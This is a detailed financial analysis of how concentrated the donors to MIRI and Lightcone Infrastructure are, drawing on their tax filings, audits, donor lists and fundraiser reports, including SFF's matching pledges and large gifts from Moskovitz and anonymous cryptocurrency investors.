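The donors who mattered most to MIRI's work in 2022–2024 may not appear in those years' contributions. Over the three years, the time restriction expired on $7.5 million of the anonymous gift, more than twice what MIRI received in new contributions. This only means that MIRI may spend the money, and nobody can trace which donor's money paid for which expense. As a rough estimate, if the $14.4 million that MIRI drew from its reserves came from all of 2021's donors in proportion to their gifts, the two donors behind the excluded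 $20.5 million paid for about 61 percent of MIRI's work from 2022 to 2024.

Whether that counts as dependence is debatable. A donor cannot threaten to withhold money already given, and according to the audits, the anonymous gift came with limits on when MIRI could spend it but not on what. The donor could still have had some influence if MIRI hoped for another gift, but MIRI's large reserves made it easier to displease a donor.

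Those reserves have since shrunk. At the end of 2021, MIRI's net assets equaled more than four years of spending at that year's rate. They equaled 2.3 years at the end of 2024 and 1.6 years at the end of 2025. In the 2025 audit, net assets without donor restrictions rose by $3.0 million because the last $6.1 million of time-restricted money became available that year and moved out of the restricted balance. MIRI's total net assets fell by $2.9 million.

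Contributions recovered to $2.3 million in 2025, helped by a fundraiser that opened in December, but equaled only 30 percent of spending. Without new gifts or other income, the $12.4 million left at the end of the year would have lasted about 19 months at the 2025 rate of spending.

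## MIRI's named large donors through 2024

MIRI publishes some of the donor names that its tax returns leave out. Its main list, *Top Contributors*, covers people and organizations that have given at least $5,000 and "wish to be recognized". Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, comes first with $15.9 million. The list omits the largest donor in MIRI's history, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave about $16 million in 2021 alone.

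### What MIRI's lists include

The current list is dated April 30, 2026. An archived copy from October 2025 still showed the previous version, dated November 13, 2021, so the public list was out of date for almost four years. The two versions give these totals for the largest donors:

| Donor | November 2021 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 |
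| Survival and Flourishing Fund | not listed | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | $1,101,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $678,994 | $788,994 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 |

The Thiel Foundation belongs to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. The Long-Term Future Fund is one of EA Funds' grantmaking funds. McCaleb developed the payment networks Ripple and Stellar.

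Each figure is a lifetime total, with no dates for individual gifts. It also includes "matching funds leveraged", so a donor may get credit for money someone else gave as a match. Adding up the list could count some dollars twice.

MIRI also publishes a count of its contributors since its founding, and seems to update it separately from the names. By November 2026 MIRI had raised the count from 4,813 to 4,872 without changing the names or the date. The count doesn't help measure concentration, because a $10 donor and Open Philanthropy each count once.

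MIRI keeps a shorter list of donors who have each given at least $500,000. It gives no amounts but includes anonymous donors. An "anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2018 and 2021" is listed first, ahead of Open Philanthropy. The list omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, although their totals on the longer list exceed $500,000. Neither list names Dustin Moskovitz, who gave MIRI $10 million in 2026.

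SFF's contribution is the hardest to determine. The 2021 version of the longer list omits SFF, but the EA Forum entry on MIRI reports nearly $900,000 from it by July 2022. MIRI may have credited SFF's early grants to the people who funded them, such as Tallinn and McCaleb. Some of the money was for other projects. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* lists an $82,000 grant that McCaleb funded in SFF's first round of 2021 and that MIRI received on behalf of AI Impacts.

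If MIRI's 2026 totals for SFF and Tallinn do not overlap, they add up to $5.0 million, slightly less than Buterin has given. SFF has other funders, so Tallinn could have given at most $5.0 million through both channels.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made four general-support grants to MIRI:

- 2016: $500,000
- 2017: $3,750,000 over three years
- 2019: $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November
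- 2020: $7,703,750 over two years

Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for stipends to programmers who wanted to move into AI safety. The five grants total $14,756,250, which is $1,800 less than Open Philanthropy's total on the 2021 list. Matching funds therefore cannot have inflated that total by much.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) announced that about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership. According to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020), other funders, whom it does not name, replaced Delo's share, and the size of the grant did not change. Good Ventures lists its part as $6,243,750, awarded in February 2020.

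Treating the $7.7 million grant as one donor's decision makes more sense than counting Good Ventures and the replacement funders separately, because Open Philanthropy let its committee for effective altruism support set the whole amount. Good Ventures alone supplied 81 percent of the money.

MIRI was also due about $1.06 million in 2020 from the 2019 grant. It calculated that the two grants together would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. The forecast was accurate, as MIRI spent $14.5 million over the two years and the $8.8 million from Open Philanthropy equaled 60 percent of that spending. The two smaller grants MIRI announced at the same time, $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, equaled less than 3 percent.

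Open Philanthropy's listed total rose by another $1,167,093 between November 2021 and April 2026. The earlier total already included the whole 2020 grant, so this must be new money. Judging by the restricted gifts in MIRI's audits, much of it was probably for AI Impacts, the research project whose money MIRI held.

### The two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

MIRI announced both gifts in one post on May 13, 2021. They are easy to confuse because both donors had made their money in Ethereum and had given before.

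The anonymous donor gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in the Ethereum-based project MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. In its newsletter, MIRI compared the gift to a multi-year grant because its terms limited spending to $2.5 million a year through 2024.

Buterin gave 1,050 ether (ETH), worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement. MIRI described the gift as a surprise and mentioned no spending limit. It ranked the gift as its third-largest contribution to date, behind the anonymous gift and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. Buterin had previously given over $1 million, which agrees with the list, where his lifetime total minus the 2021 gift is $1,033,057.

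MIRI's 2021 tax return helps confirm the $16,085,297 value that the audits imply for the anonymous gift. That value is $492,468 more than the sale brought in. MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its market value on the day of the gift and reports any later gain or loss separately. According to ProPublica, the return shows a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, which is within $3,000 of the difference. So the tokens very likely lost about 3 percent of their value before MIRI sold them.

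MIRI's accounts of this donor's earlier giving conflict. The 2021 announcement mentions a gift of $1.01 million in ETH in 2017, but the list of donors above $500,000 dates this donor's gifts to 2018 and 2021 and attributes a 2017 gift to "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor". That list seems to run from largest to smallest, and it places the 2017 investor between the Thiel Foundation and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. If so, the 2017 investor gave between $1.1 million and $1.63 million, more than the $1.01 million in the announcement. The simplest explanation is that there were two investors and the announcement gave the wrong year. This donor's lifetime total is about $17 million either way.

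### The largest donor's share in each year

Dividing a gift by the contributions on that year's return gives the largest donor's share only if MIRI recorded the gift in that year. This is a problem for multi-year grants. MIRI's audits use accrual accounting, so it would normally have recorded an unconditional grant in full when the funder promised it, and a conditional grant as it met the conditions.

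The table shows both possibilities for Open Philanthropy's general-support grants. The last column assumes Open Philanthropy paid the 2017 grant in equal parts in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It assigns $1.06 million of the 2019 grant to 2020, as MIRI did, and uses MIRI's average of $4.38 million for 2020. The anonymous gift arrived all at once, so its share is the same in both columns.

| Year | Contributions | Largest donor with a known amount | Share if recorded when promised | Share if recorded when paid |
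|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | Open Philanthropy | 22% | 22% |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | Open Philanthropy | 64% | 21% |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | Open Philanthropy | no new grant | 23% |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | Open Philanthropy | 58% | 62% |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | Open Philanthropy | 101% | 57% |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | Anonymous investor | 62% | 62% |

The two columns are alternatives, not the ends of a range. If MIRI recorded the whole 2017 grant in 2017, that year's contributions include all $3.75 million, so dividing only the first payment by that total would give a meaningless number.

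A 101 percent share of 2020 contributions is impossible, so MIRI cannot have recorded the full grant that year. It may have recorded each payment as it arrived. It may also have recorded Good Ventures' $6.24 million in 2020 and the other funders' money later, in which case Good Ventures alone supplied 82 percent of the year's contributions. Open Philanthropy was clearly the dominant donor in 2020, but we can't determine its exact share from the records.

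The figure for 2018 is the least certain because MIRI's lists give no amount for that year, and the anonymous investor may have given more than Open Philanthropy.

In 2021 the anonymous investor gave 62 percent of contributions and Buterin gave 17 percent. These two gifts alone put the year's concentration index at 0.42 or higher, so MIRI had at most 2.4 effective donors.

Using a longer period avoids most of the timing problem. MIRI received $51.6 million from 2016 to 2021. All five of Open Philanthropy's grants fall within those years, and almost certainly all of Buterin's gifts do too.

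| Donor, 2016–2021 | Amount | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor | $17.1 million | 33% |
| Open Philanthropy | $14.8 million | 29% |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million | 10% |
| Everyone else | $14.3 million | 28% |

The index for the six years is at least 0.20, so MIRI had at most five effective donors. Three donors gave 72 percent of the money. Open Philanthropy's share depends heavily on whether the period includes the cryptocurrency windfall. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of contributions from 2016 to 2020 if MIRI recorded the grants when it received them.

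For earlier and later years, only rough limits on a donor's share are possible. The Thiel Foundation gave almost all of its $1,627,000 before 2015. If it gave the full amount from 2010 to 2014, that would be a third of MIRI's contributions in those years. Any part given before 2010 would lower the share.

MIRI announced no gift of comparable size for 2022, 2023 or 2024. If the whole increase in Open Philanthropy's listed total arrived in those three years, it made up 34 percent of the $3.4 million in contributions. Buterin's listed total did not change.

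### Who is behind line 5?

MIRI reported $4,378,600 in contributions above the per-donor cap on line 5 of its 2024 Schedule A. That is much less than Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant and only $441 more than Buterin's 2021 gift.

If Good Ventures, a private foundation, had paid its $6,243,750 directly to MIRI, MIRI should have reported everything above the $361,380 threshold on line 5. That would be $5.88 million, $1.5 million more than MIRI reported for all its capped donors combined. Assuming MIRI filled in the form correctly, at least $1.5 million of Good Ventures' money was not subject to the cap.

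Timing cannot explain this, because the schedule covers both years of the grant. The two cryptocurrency gifts account for all of the $20.5 million missing from the schedule, so MIRI does not seem to have excluded any part of the grant as an unusual grant either.

The most likely explanation is that some or all of the money came through a publicly supported charity, such as the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, whose grants are exempt from the cap. This is an inference, because Good Ventures' grant page does not name the legal payer. The foundation's returns for 2020 and 2021, which must list its grantees, could settle the question.

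MIRI's previous Schedule A, for 2019 to 2023, is further evidence that Open Philanthropy's money was exempt. If that return used the same yearly amounts, its line 5 was about $4.25 million, and line 5 rose by about $126,000 on the new return, which dropped 2019 and added 2024. If the cap had applied to Open Philanthropy's grants, line 5 should have fallen, because Open Philanthropy paid MIRI at least $1.06 million in 2019. The new return's lower threshold would have added back only $70,000, and line 5 would have fallen even if Open Philanthropy had given every dollar that MIRI received in 2024.

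But if Open Philanthropy's money was exempt, it is hard to find other donors who could have produced an excess of $4.4 million. The six individuals other than Buterin with listed totals above $500,000 would account for $2.7 million of that, even if they had given everything between 2020 and 2024. SFF could account for the rest only if more than $2 million of its $3.4 million had arrived by 2024. That is unlikely, because the $3.4 million probably includes SFF's $1.6 million match from the 2025 fundraiser.

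Buterin's gift could explain the gap if MIRI mistakenly included it on line 5. MIRI almost certainly left the gift out of its total on line 4 as an unusual grant, so it should have left it out of line 5 too. If MIRI did include it, Buterin would account for $4,016,779 of the excess (his gift minus the threshold), and one other donor who gave about $723,000 over the five years would account for the rest. With the same two donors, line 5 on the previous return would have been about $4.24 million, close to the actual $4.25 million.

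On this theory, the $441 difference between line 5 and Buterin's gift would still be a coincidence, because line 5 would contain only part of his gift plus part of someone else's. The correct public support percentage would be 88%, not 66%. But there is no direct evidence of such an error, and another explanation fits nearly as well. Good Ventures may have paid up to $4.74 million of the 2020 grant directly and sent the rest, along with the 2019 money, through an exempt charity.

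MIRI's 2025 return should help decide between these explanations, since its Schedule A will cover 2021 to 2025. If MIRI mistakenly counted Buterin's gift and does so again, line 5 will stay above $4.1 million. If the excess came from Open Philanthropy's grant, line 5 will fall by roughly the capped amount MIRI recorded in 2020.

Either way, line 5 gives little information about MIRI's largest donor. Based on Schedule A alone, no capped donor could have supplied more than 29 percent of the gifts MIRI counted for 2020 to 2024, but Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant made up 47 percent of them.

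## MIRI's fundraisers and the large gifts of 2026

MIRI's reports on its public fundraisers are the best evidence of how many people give to it. The number of donors per campaign has hardly changed since 2017, while the amount they gave has varied more than threefold.

### Donor counts from 2015 to 2025

| Campaign | Raised, including matches | Matching money | Donor count | Average without matches |
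|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | none | 263 | $2,403 |
| December 2017 | $2,504,625 | $300,000 | 358 | $6,158 |
| Late 2018 | $951,817 | about $352,000 | 348 | about $1,720 |
| December 2025 | $3,409,437 | $1,607,000 | about 350 | about $5,150 |

The table omits the 2016 and 2019 campaigns because reliable donor counts for them are hard to find. The averages are only roughly comparable. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, explained that the 2015 campaign had no match because the large donors who would normally have funded one were giving to the campaign directly. The 2017 total includes a $300,000 match, which MIRI (2017) noted during the campaign, and probably some employer matching money. The 2018 matching figure also includes employer matching.

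Between 2017 and 2018, the number of donors fell by 10 and the amount raised fell by 62 percent, or $1.55 million. A drop in cryptocurrency donations explains the difference. They fell from about $1.65 million (66 percent of the 2017 total) to $57,000 (about 6 percent of the 2018 total), which is slightly more than the whole decline.

MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) breaks the 2017 total down by size of gift. This is the only campaign for which readers can check how much of the money came from large gifts, which the donor count doesn't show.

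| Donors in the 2017 campaign | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | 30.5% |
| Christian Calderon, a bitcoin investor | $367,575 | 14.7% |
| Three poker players, as a match | $300,000 | 12.0% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | 4.0% |
| Marius van Voorden, a bitcoin investor | $59,251 | 2.4% |
| 42 donors of $5,000 to $50,000 | $631,595 | 25.2% |
| 75 donors of $500 to $5,000 | $113,556 | 4.5% |
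| Everyone else, about 234 donors | $168,678 | 6.7% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. It must contain something besides small gifts, because 234 people who each gave less than $500 would have given less than $117,000 in total. Employers' matching money is a likely candidate.

About 49 of the campaign's 358 donors gave 89 percent of the money, and the rest gave at most 11 percent. Counting the poker players' match as one donor, the concentration index is about 0.13, which is equivalent to about 7.5 effective donors. The total number of donors is uncertain, since MIRI gave it as 341 in a newsletter.

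The same page mentions a gift of $1.01 million in ether in May 2017. This changes the likely reason MIRI's accounts of its anonymous investor's early giving conflict. The 2021 announcement seems to have had the right year for that gift, so either the announcement or MIRI's donor list probably credited it to the wrong investor.

One of the matches in 2018 rewarded the number of donors as well as the amount they gave. WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, divided a pool of money among 18 charities using a formula Buterin had helped design. In the formula's standard form, a charity's total before scaling to fit the pool is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A hundred gifts of $1 would total $10,000, including the match, while one gift of $100 would total only $100. According to MIRI, its supporters made 64 qualifying donations and won over 91 percent of the pool. Such a match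 encourages supporters to recruit friends for small gifts, which can raise the donor count without much changing how far the charity depends on its largest donors.

### The December 2025 campaign

MIRI set a target of $6 million for this campaign, enough to bring its reserves to two years of spending. It hoped for $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Donors gave $1,802,437, or 41 percent of the $4.4 million.

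MIRI described the result as its strongest ever, which is true only if the match is counted. Excluding matching funds, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017, about $400,000 more than in 2025.

Of the roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before. They gave about $1.12 million, or 62 percent of the money, an average of $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave the other 38 percent, an average of $3,500 each. The 155 returning donors are about 3 percent of the roughly 4,800 people who have ever given to MIRI.

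MIRI had warned at the start that it did not know how many past funders would support its turn from technical research to public communication and policy. An employee suggested another limit on the donor base in the comments on MIRI's EA Forum post about the campaign. MIRI seeks donors who will fund a range of experiments, many of which may fail, the employee wrote, and people who want to buy a specific, known product should give it less of their money. The employee added that MIRI had a sense that allies would fund particular projects if it fell short.

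MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one, according to its footnotes. If 40 people had each given $2,000 anonymously, MIRI would have counted them as a single donor of $80,000, and the true number of donors would be 39 higher than the published one. MIRI doesn't say how much of the $1.8 million was anonymous, or whether it counted the combined entry as a new or returning donor.

MIRI uses accrual accounting, so it also assigns to December some money that arrived in the first quarter of 2026. Its count was just over $1.6 million in January 2026 and rose to $1.8 million after it added pledged payments, checks mailed before the end of December, employers' matches and grants from donor-advised funds.

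MIRI's report gives two totals for the campaign, $3,402,437 in its chart and $3,409,437 in its text. They differ by $7,000 because the chart rounds the match to $1.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its 2025 recommendation for MIRI as $1,607,000, and adding that to the $1,802,437 from donors gives the total in the text.

### How much the top 50 gave

MIRI attributes the $1.8 million to "small donors", but it thanks about 50 people in its report who gave roughly $5,000 or more. At least three of those it names, Edwin Evans, Richard Schwall and Blake Borgeson, have lifetime totals above $500,000 on MIRI's list of top contributors. MIRI seems to mean "small" compared with the gifts of several million dollars that it announced in the same report.

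Based on the published numbers, these 50 people could have given anywhere from about 17 percent to more than 99 percent of the total. The low end, about $302,000, assumes that each of the other 300 donors gave just under $5,000, or almost $1.5 million together. The high end assumes that those 300 donors gave $20 each.

The split between returning and new donors raises the minimum for the top 50. If all 155 returning donors had given $5,000, their gifts would have totaled $775,000. They gave about $1,117,500, so at least $342,500 must have come from the portions of gifts above $5,000, and only the top 50 gave more than $5,000. Adding the first $5,000 from each of the 50 brings their total to at least $592,500, or 33 percent. This assumes that the combined entry for anonymous donors is not a large sum outside the top 50. If it is, the minimum would be lower.

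The true share is probably much closer to the top of the range. In 2017 almost the same number of donors gave $5,000 or more, and the rest averaged at most about $900. If the other 300 donors in 2025 also averaged $900, the top 50 supplied about 85 percent of the $1.8 million. This estimate is rough, because the 2017 campaign took place during a cryptocurrency boom and the 2025 campaign during a downturn. But it suggests that the other 300 donors gave a few hundred thousand dollars, enough to cover about two weeks of MIRI's spending.

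### How the matching pledge worked

SFF's pledge made one funder's money depend on what other donors gave. If outside donors give D, the matching rate is r and the pledge has a limit of L, the funder pays

M = the smaller of r × D and L

Until the pledge reaches its limit, the funder's share of the combined total is r / (1 + r), where r is the matching rate. SFF offers rates from 0.25x to 4x, so this share ranges from 20 to 80 percent. MIRI's rate was 1x, and its donors gave more than the limit, so SFF's share of the campaign ended below half, at 47 percent. That share alone puts the concentration index at 0.22 or higher, which means at most 4.5 effective donors.

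A charity chooses its own matching rate when it applies, and the choice affects its chances of a grant. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF's algorithm estimates how valuable the charity's grant would be if the match also attracts outside money, divides that by the value of the grant alone, and multiplies the evaluators' ratings of the charity by the result. Lower rates give applicants a larger boost because they attract more outside money per matching dollar, but they also make the pledge harder to claim. At 0.25x, MIRI's $1.8 million in donations would have earned it only about $450,000.

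SFF says the program aims to make charities more independent and to diversify the funding of causes that SFF has traditionally supported. SFF also wants to defer partly to other donors on how much a charity should receive.

The rules only partly serve those aims, because the match depends on how much outside money a charity raises, not on how many people give it. Foundations and wealthy philanthropists qualify, so one gift of $1.6 million could have secured MIRI's whole match. A charity may ask SFF to exclude a regular large donor but doesn't have to. Money from the funder of the match never qualifies, even if it arrives indirectly, so Jaan Tallinn could not match his own gifts.

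Gifts that donors had already planned count toward the match, and donors need not know about it. Claiming the full pledge is therefore weak evidence that the match attracted new money. MIRI received 71 percent of its donations on or after December 25. It had raised $1,220,010 by the end of December 30, still short of the limit, and raised another $582,427 on the last day. MIRI credits this to donors who rallied to secure the match. But December 31 was also the last day for US donors to make gifts deductible from their 2025 taxes, and donations to charities often surge then.

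It is less clear how much of the $1,607,000 MIRI would have lost without those donations. SFF lists $1,392,000 of this as a matching pledge and $215,000 as a speculation grant, which it can award before a funding round finishes. MIRI told donors that it would receive the grant only if they matched it. Both accounts can be right, because SFF made some of that round's speculation grants conditional on matching.

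MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both evaluators in the round that recommended the money, an apparent conflict of interest. They served on SFF's main panel, whose evaluators accounted for only $46,000 of the recommendation. The other $1,561,000 came from three evaluators on a separate panel, the Freedom Track. Evaluators could discuss applications with one another across the round, and Tallinn had the final say on the amounts.

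### The gifts of 2026

In January 2026 a donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's $6 million goal. The fundraiser was about $2.8 million short at the time, by MIRI's first count. Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts in June and kept the first donor's name private. The anonymous cryptocurrency gift that MIRI received in 2021 was larger than either.

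The table adds these gifts to the December campaign.

| Source | Amount | Share | Added to the concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% | 0.376 |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% | 0.032 |
| SFF match | $1,607,000 | 10% | 0.010 |
| About 350 campaign donors | $1,802,437 | 11% | 0.012 at most |
| Total | $16,309,437 | 100% | 0.42 to 0.43 |

MIRI had between 2.3 and 2.4 effective donors in this period. In this case, the missing details about small donors barely affect the estimate. These roughly 350 people make up more than 99 percent of the donors but gave only 11 percent of the money, or $1.8 million. Even if one person had given that entire amount, the index would rise by only 0.012.

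These gifts will probably look even more concentrated in MIRI's 2026 tax return. The 2025 audit shows $2.29 million in contributions for the year. The campaign's donors gave $1.80 million of that, which leaves less than $500,000 for everything else, so MIRI must have recorded most of the SFF match in 2026. This is plausible under SFF's rules, because its pledges are not legally binding and it pays only after the quarter ends and it has verified the donations. Moskovitz therefore gave about 70 percent of the known contributions for 2026, although later gifts will lower that share. Most of the contributions in the 2025 return, by contrast, should be from the public campaign.

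Moskovitz's $10 million gift equals 15 months of spending at the $8 million a year that MIRI expected to spend in 2026. But MIRI did not need the gift to reach its reserve target of $16 million, or two years of spending. It had $12.4 million in net assets at the end of 2025, and the anonymous gift and the match would have brought it to between $16.4 million and $16.9 million. With Moskovitz's gift, the total is around $26 million to $27 million, more than three years of spending. The gift dominates MIRI's recent income, but it mainly gave MIRI room to grow and more time before it has to raise money again.

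### How Moskovitz's $10 million reached MIRI

MIRI's announcement credits Moskovitz personally and doesn't mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. It doesn't identify the legal payer, so the gift could have come from a personal account, a foundation or a donor-advised fund. It also mentions no conditions on how or when MIRI may spend the money.

Tax filings could settle this if a foundation such as Good Ventures paid, but its 2026 return will probably not be public before late 2027.

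MIRI's own Schedule A also depends on who paid. If Moskovitz and the anonymous donor both gave directly, all but about $900,000 of their $12.9 million would be above the 2 percent cap. As a rough estimate, MIRI's public support for 2022 to 2026 would then be 30 to 40 percent, close to the one third it needs to pass the main test, unless MIRI excluded the gifts as unusual grants. If sponsors of donor-advised funds paid, the full amount could count as public support.

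Attributing the new gift to Moskovitz also changes the ranking of MIRI's donors over its whole history. With the gift added to Open Philanthropy's listed total, the philanthropy of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has given or directed about $25.9 million, though other funders supplied some of that money. This total is well above the roughly $17 million from the anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

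The couple's money may also move through other channels. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), an extract from a New York Times article, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in the AI company Anthropic to a nonprofit in early 2025. The stake was worth billions of dollars by November 2026. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, and the article does not connect it to MIRI. The article describes Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and quotes his view that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which is closer to MIRI's position than his early investment in the company might suggest.

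Moskovitz also plans to give about $5 million to the first round of a new grant program, according to its 2026 announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. Tallinn has offered the program $10 million if other funders provide another $10 million. His offer depends on reaching that fixed threshold, whereas MIRI's match would have paid out in proportion to donations.

A gift that makes up most of a charity's income can still be a small expense for the donor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025, mostly with money from Tuna and Moskovitz. The $10 million for MIRI is 2.5 percent of that amount.

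## Lightcone's tax filings and large funders

MIRI has filed its own tax returns for more than two decades, but Lightcone spent most of its history as a project of another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), best known for its workshops on reasoning. Lightcone's early funding is therefore reported in CFAR's returns, combined with everything else CFAR raised. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* page.

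| Year | Contributions | Spending | Liabilities at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 1.01 |
| 2020 | 1.62 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 4.36 | 3.65 | 1.15 |
| 2022 | 11.15 | 10.16 | 21.36 |
| 2023 | 8.49 | 9.41 | 23.60 |

Lightcone probably explains most of the growth. Eight of the ten salaried people on CFAR's 2023 list of officers and key employees were "team leads" from Lightcone, including Oliver Habryka, who runs it. They earned $1.70 million of the $1.83 million on the list. Habryka (2024) wrote in a fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that Lightcone shrank from an $8 million-a-year organization to a $3 million one during 2023. If Lightcone spent $8 million in 2022, it accounted for nearly four fifths of CFAR's spending that year.

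The 2022 jump in liabilities came from the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven. CFAR reported the purchase on that year's return, according to a summary on the charity site Give Freely.

### Lightcone's own return

Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. (EIN 92-0861538) has existed since 2022 but had only $50 at the start of 2024. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, Habryka wrote that the new charity would replace the arrangement with CFAR. Many of the staff would move to it, and others would work for it under contract from CFAR.

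Siviq, which republishes IRS data, has one return for the new charity, for 2024:

- Contributions: $1,572,534
- Program revenue: $5,000
- Spending: $818,217
- Net assets at year end: $759,367

These figures cover only part of Lightcone. Lighthaven alone earned about $1.8 million in 2024, by Habryka's account, and the figures include almost none of it. Lightcone Rose Garden LLC owns the campus, and the return lists it as an outside organization that received a $158,765 grant. CFAR's 2023 return includes $457,253 in rental income, so the LLC's finances were probably still part of CFAR's in 2024. CFAR also still employed most of the staff. Habryka went without a salary for most of the year, and the new charity paid him only $3,000.

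To see all of Lightcone's money for 2024, a reader would have to add CFAR's 2024 return to this one and subtract CFAR's own programs.

Schedule A does not help much either. Lightcone files under Part III and ticked the box for charities in their first five years, so it did not report a public support percentage, but its figures give one of 89.9 percent. Lightcone subtracted $158,765 received from disqualified persons, such as substantial contributors, from total support of $1,577,534.

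That percentage isn't reliable, because the amount subtracted matches the grant to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC to the dollar. Whoever prepared the return may have entered this outgoing grant where a donor's gift belonged. Alternatively, a large donor may have given exactly this sum for the campus, and Lightcone may have passed it on.

The return also shows that Lightcone received two gifts of publicly traded shares worth a total of $190,217, so at least one was worth $95,000 or more, or 6 percent of the year's contributions. Schedule B would show how much each large donor gave, but the public data replaces both names and amounts with "RESTRICTED". Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* page gives no rating, for lack of public data.

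The EIN helps identify Lightcone Infrastructure's return, because a much larger charity has a similar name. The Lightcone Foundation of Sparks, Nevada (EIN 92-0636259) supports the Future of Life Foundation and reported $163.3 million in revenue for 2022, according to Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation* page. That revenue is about a hundred times what Lightcone Infrastructure reported for 2024.

### Money for other people's projects

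Lightcone has itself become a fiscal sponsor. In 2025 it received around $1 million for projects it sponsors. It charges them no fee, although sponsors usually keep 6 to 12 percent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported four of these projects in its 2025 round: AI Lab Watch ($371,000), Missing Measures ($338,000), and the researchers John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000).

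Habryka put donations for Lightcone's own work in 2025 at about $3.1 million. He seems to have left out the sponsored projects, since he matched the figure to Lightcone's own net spending. If so, the 2025 return should show contributions of about $4.1 million, a third more than Lightcone could spend on its own work.

Lightcone's 2024 return already includes some money of this kind. It lists a $54,060 grant for a workshop on computer hardware that could help enforce rules on AI, and $170,000 that Lightcone sent to researchers in Europe.

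The distortion could grow. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund became a Lightcone program in 2025, so gifts that the fund passes on as grants may now count as Lightcone's contributions. The millions that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have offered to the Lightcone Commons grant program would also count if that money goes through Lightcone's accounts.

### The funders who left

Habryka says Lightcone's biggest funders up to 2023 were Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking program of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Of the three, only SFF was still giving by November 2024. The table lists the large sources of money with known dates.

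| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Until about 2023 | Roughly a third of funding in 2022 |
| FTX | 2022 | About $3.4 million, half of it later paid back |
| Jaan Tallinn's company | 2022 | $20 million loan |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2023 | $1,000,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | 2023 | $1,000,000 |
| Tallinn and SFF's parent organization | By November 2024 | $1.7 million for the FTX settlement |
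| EA Infrastructure Fund | Mid-2025 | Lightcone announced no amount |
| SFF | 2025 round | $1,311,000 recommended |

The estimate for Open Philanthropy comes from a calculation in Habryka's appeal. He wrote that, compared to 2022, two thirds of Lightcone's funding had disappeared and another sixth would go toward an old debt, which left one sixth. These fractions are consistent with the three institutions each having supplied about a third. A third of $8 million would be about $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, though Habryka warned that he was speaking "extremely roughly".

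Habryka and Open Philanthropy's grantmaker gave overlapping but different accounts of why Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone. According to Habryka (2024), Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. He attributed this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation and to a rule against funding "rationality community building" even where it helps AI safety researchers. He believed most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. A year later he wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still seemed to have some kind of blacklist.

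Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, replied publicly to the 2024 appeal. He agreed that Good Ventures had decided to stop funding this area, and he considered LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum strongly positive for AI safety. But he said Open Philanthropy had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He also suspected that extra money does less at LessWrong than at many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content for free.

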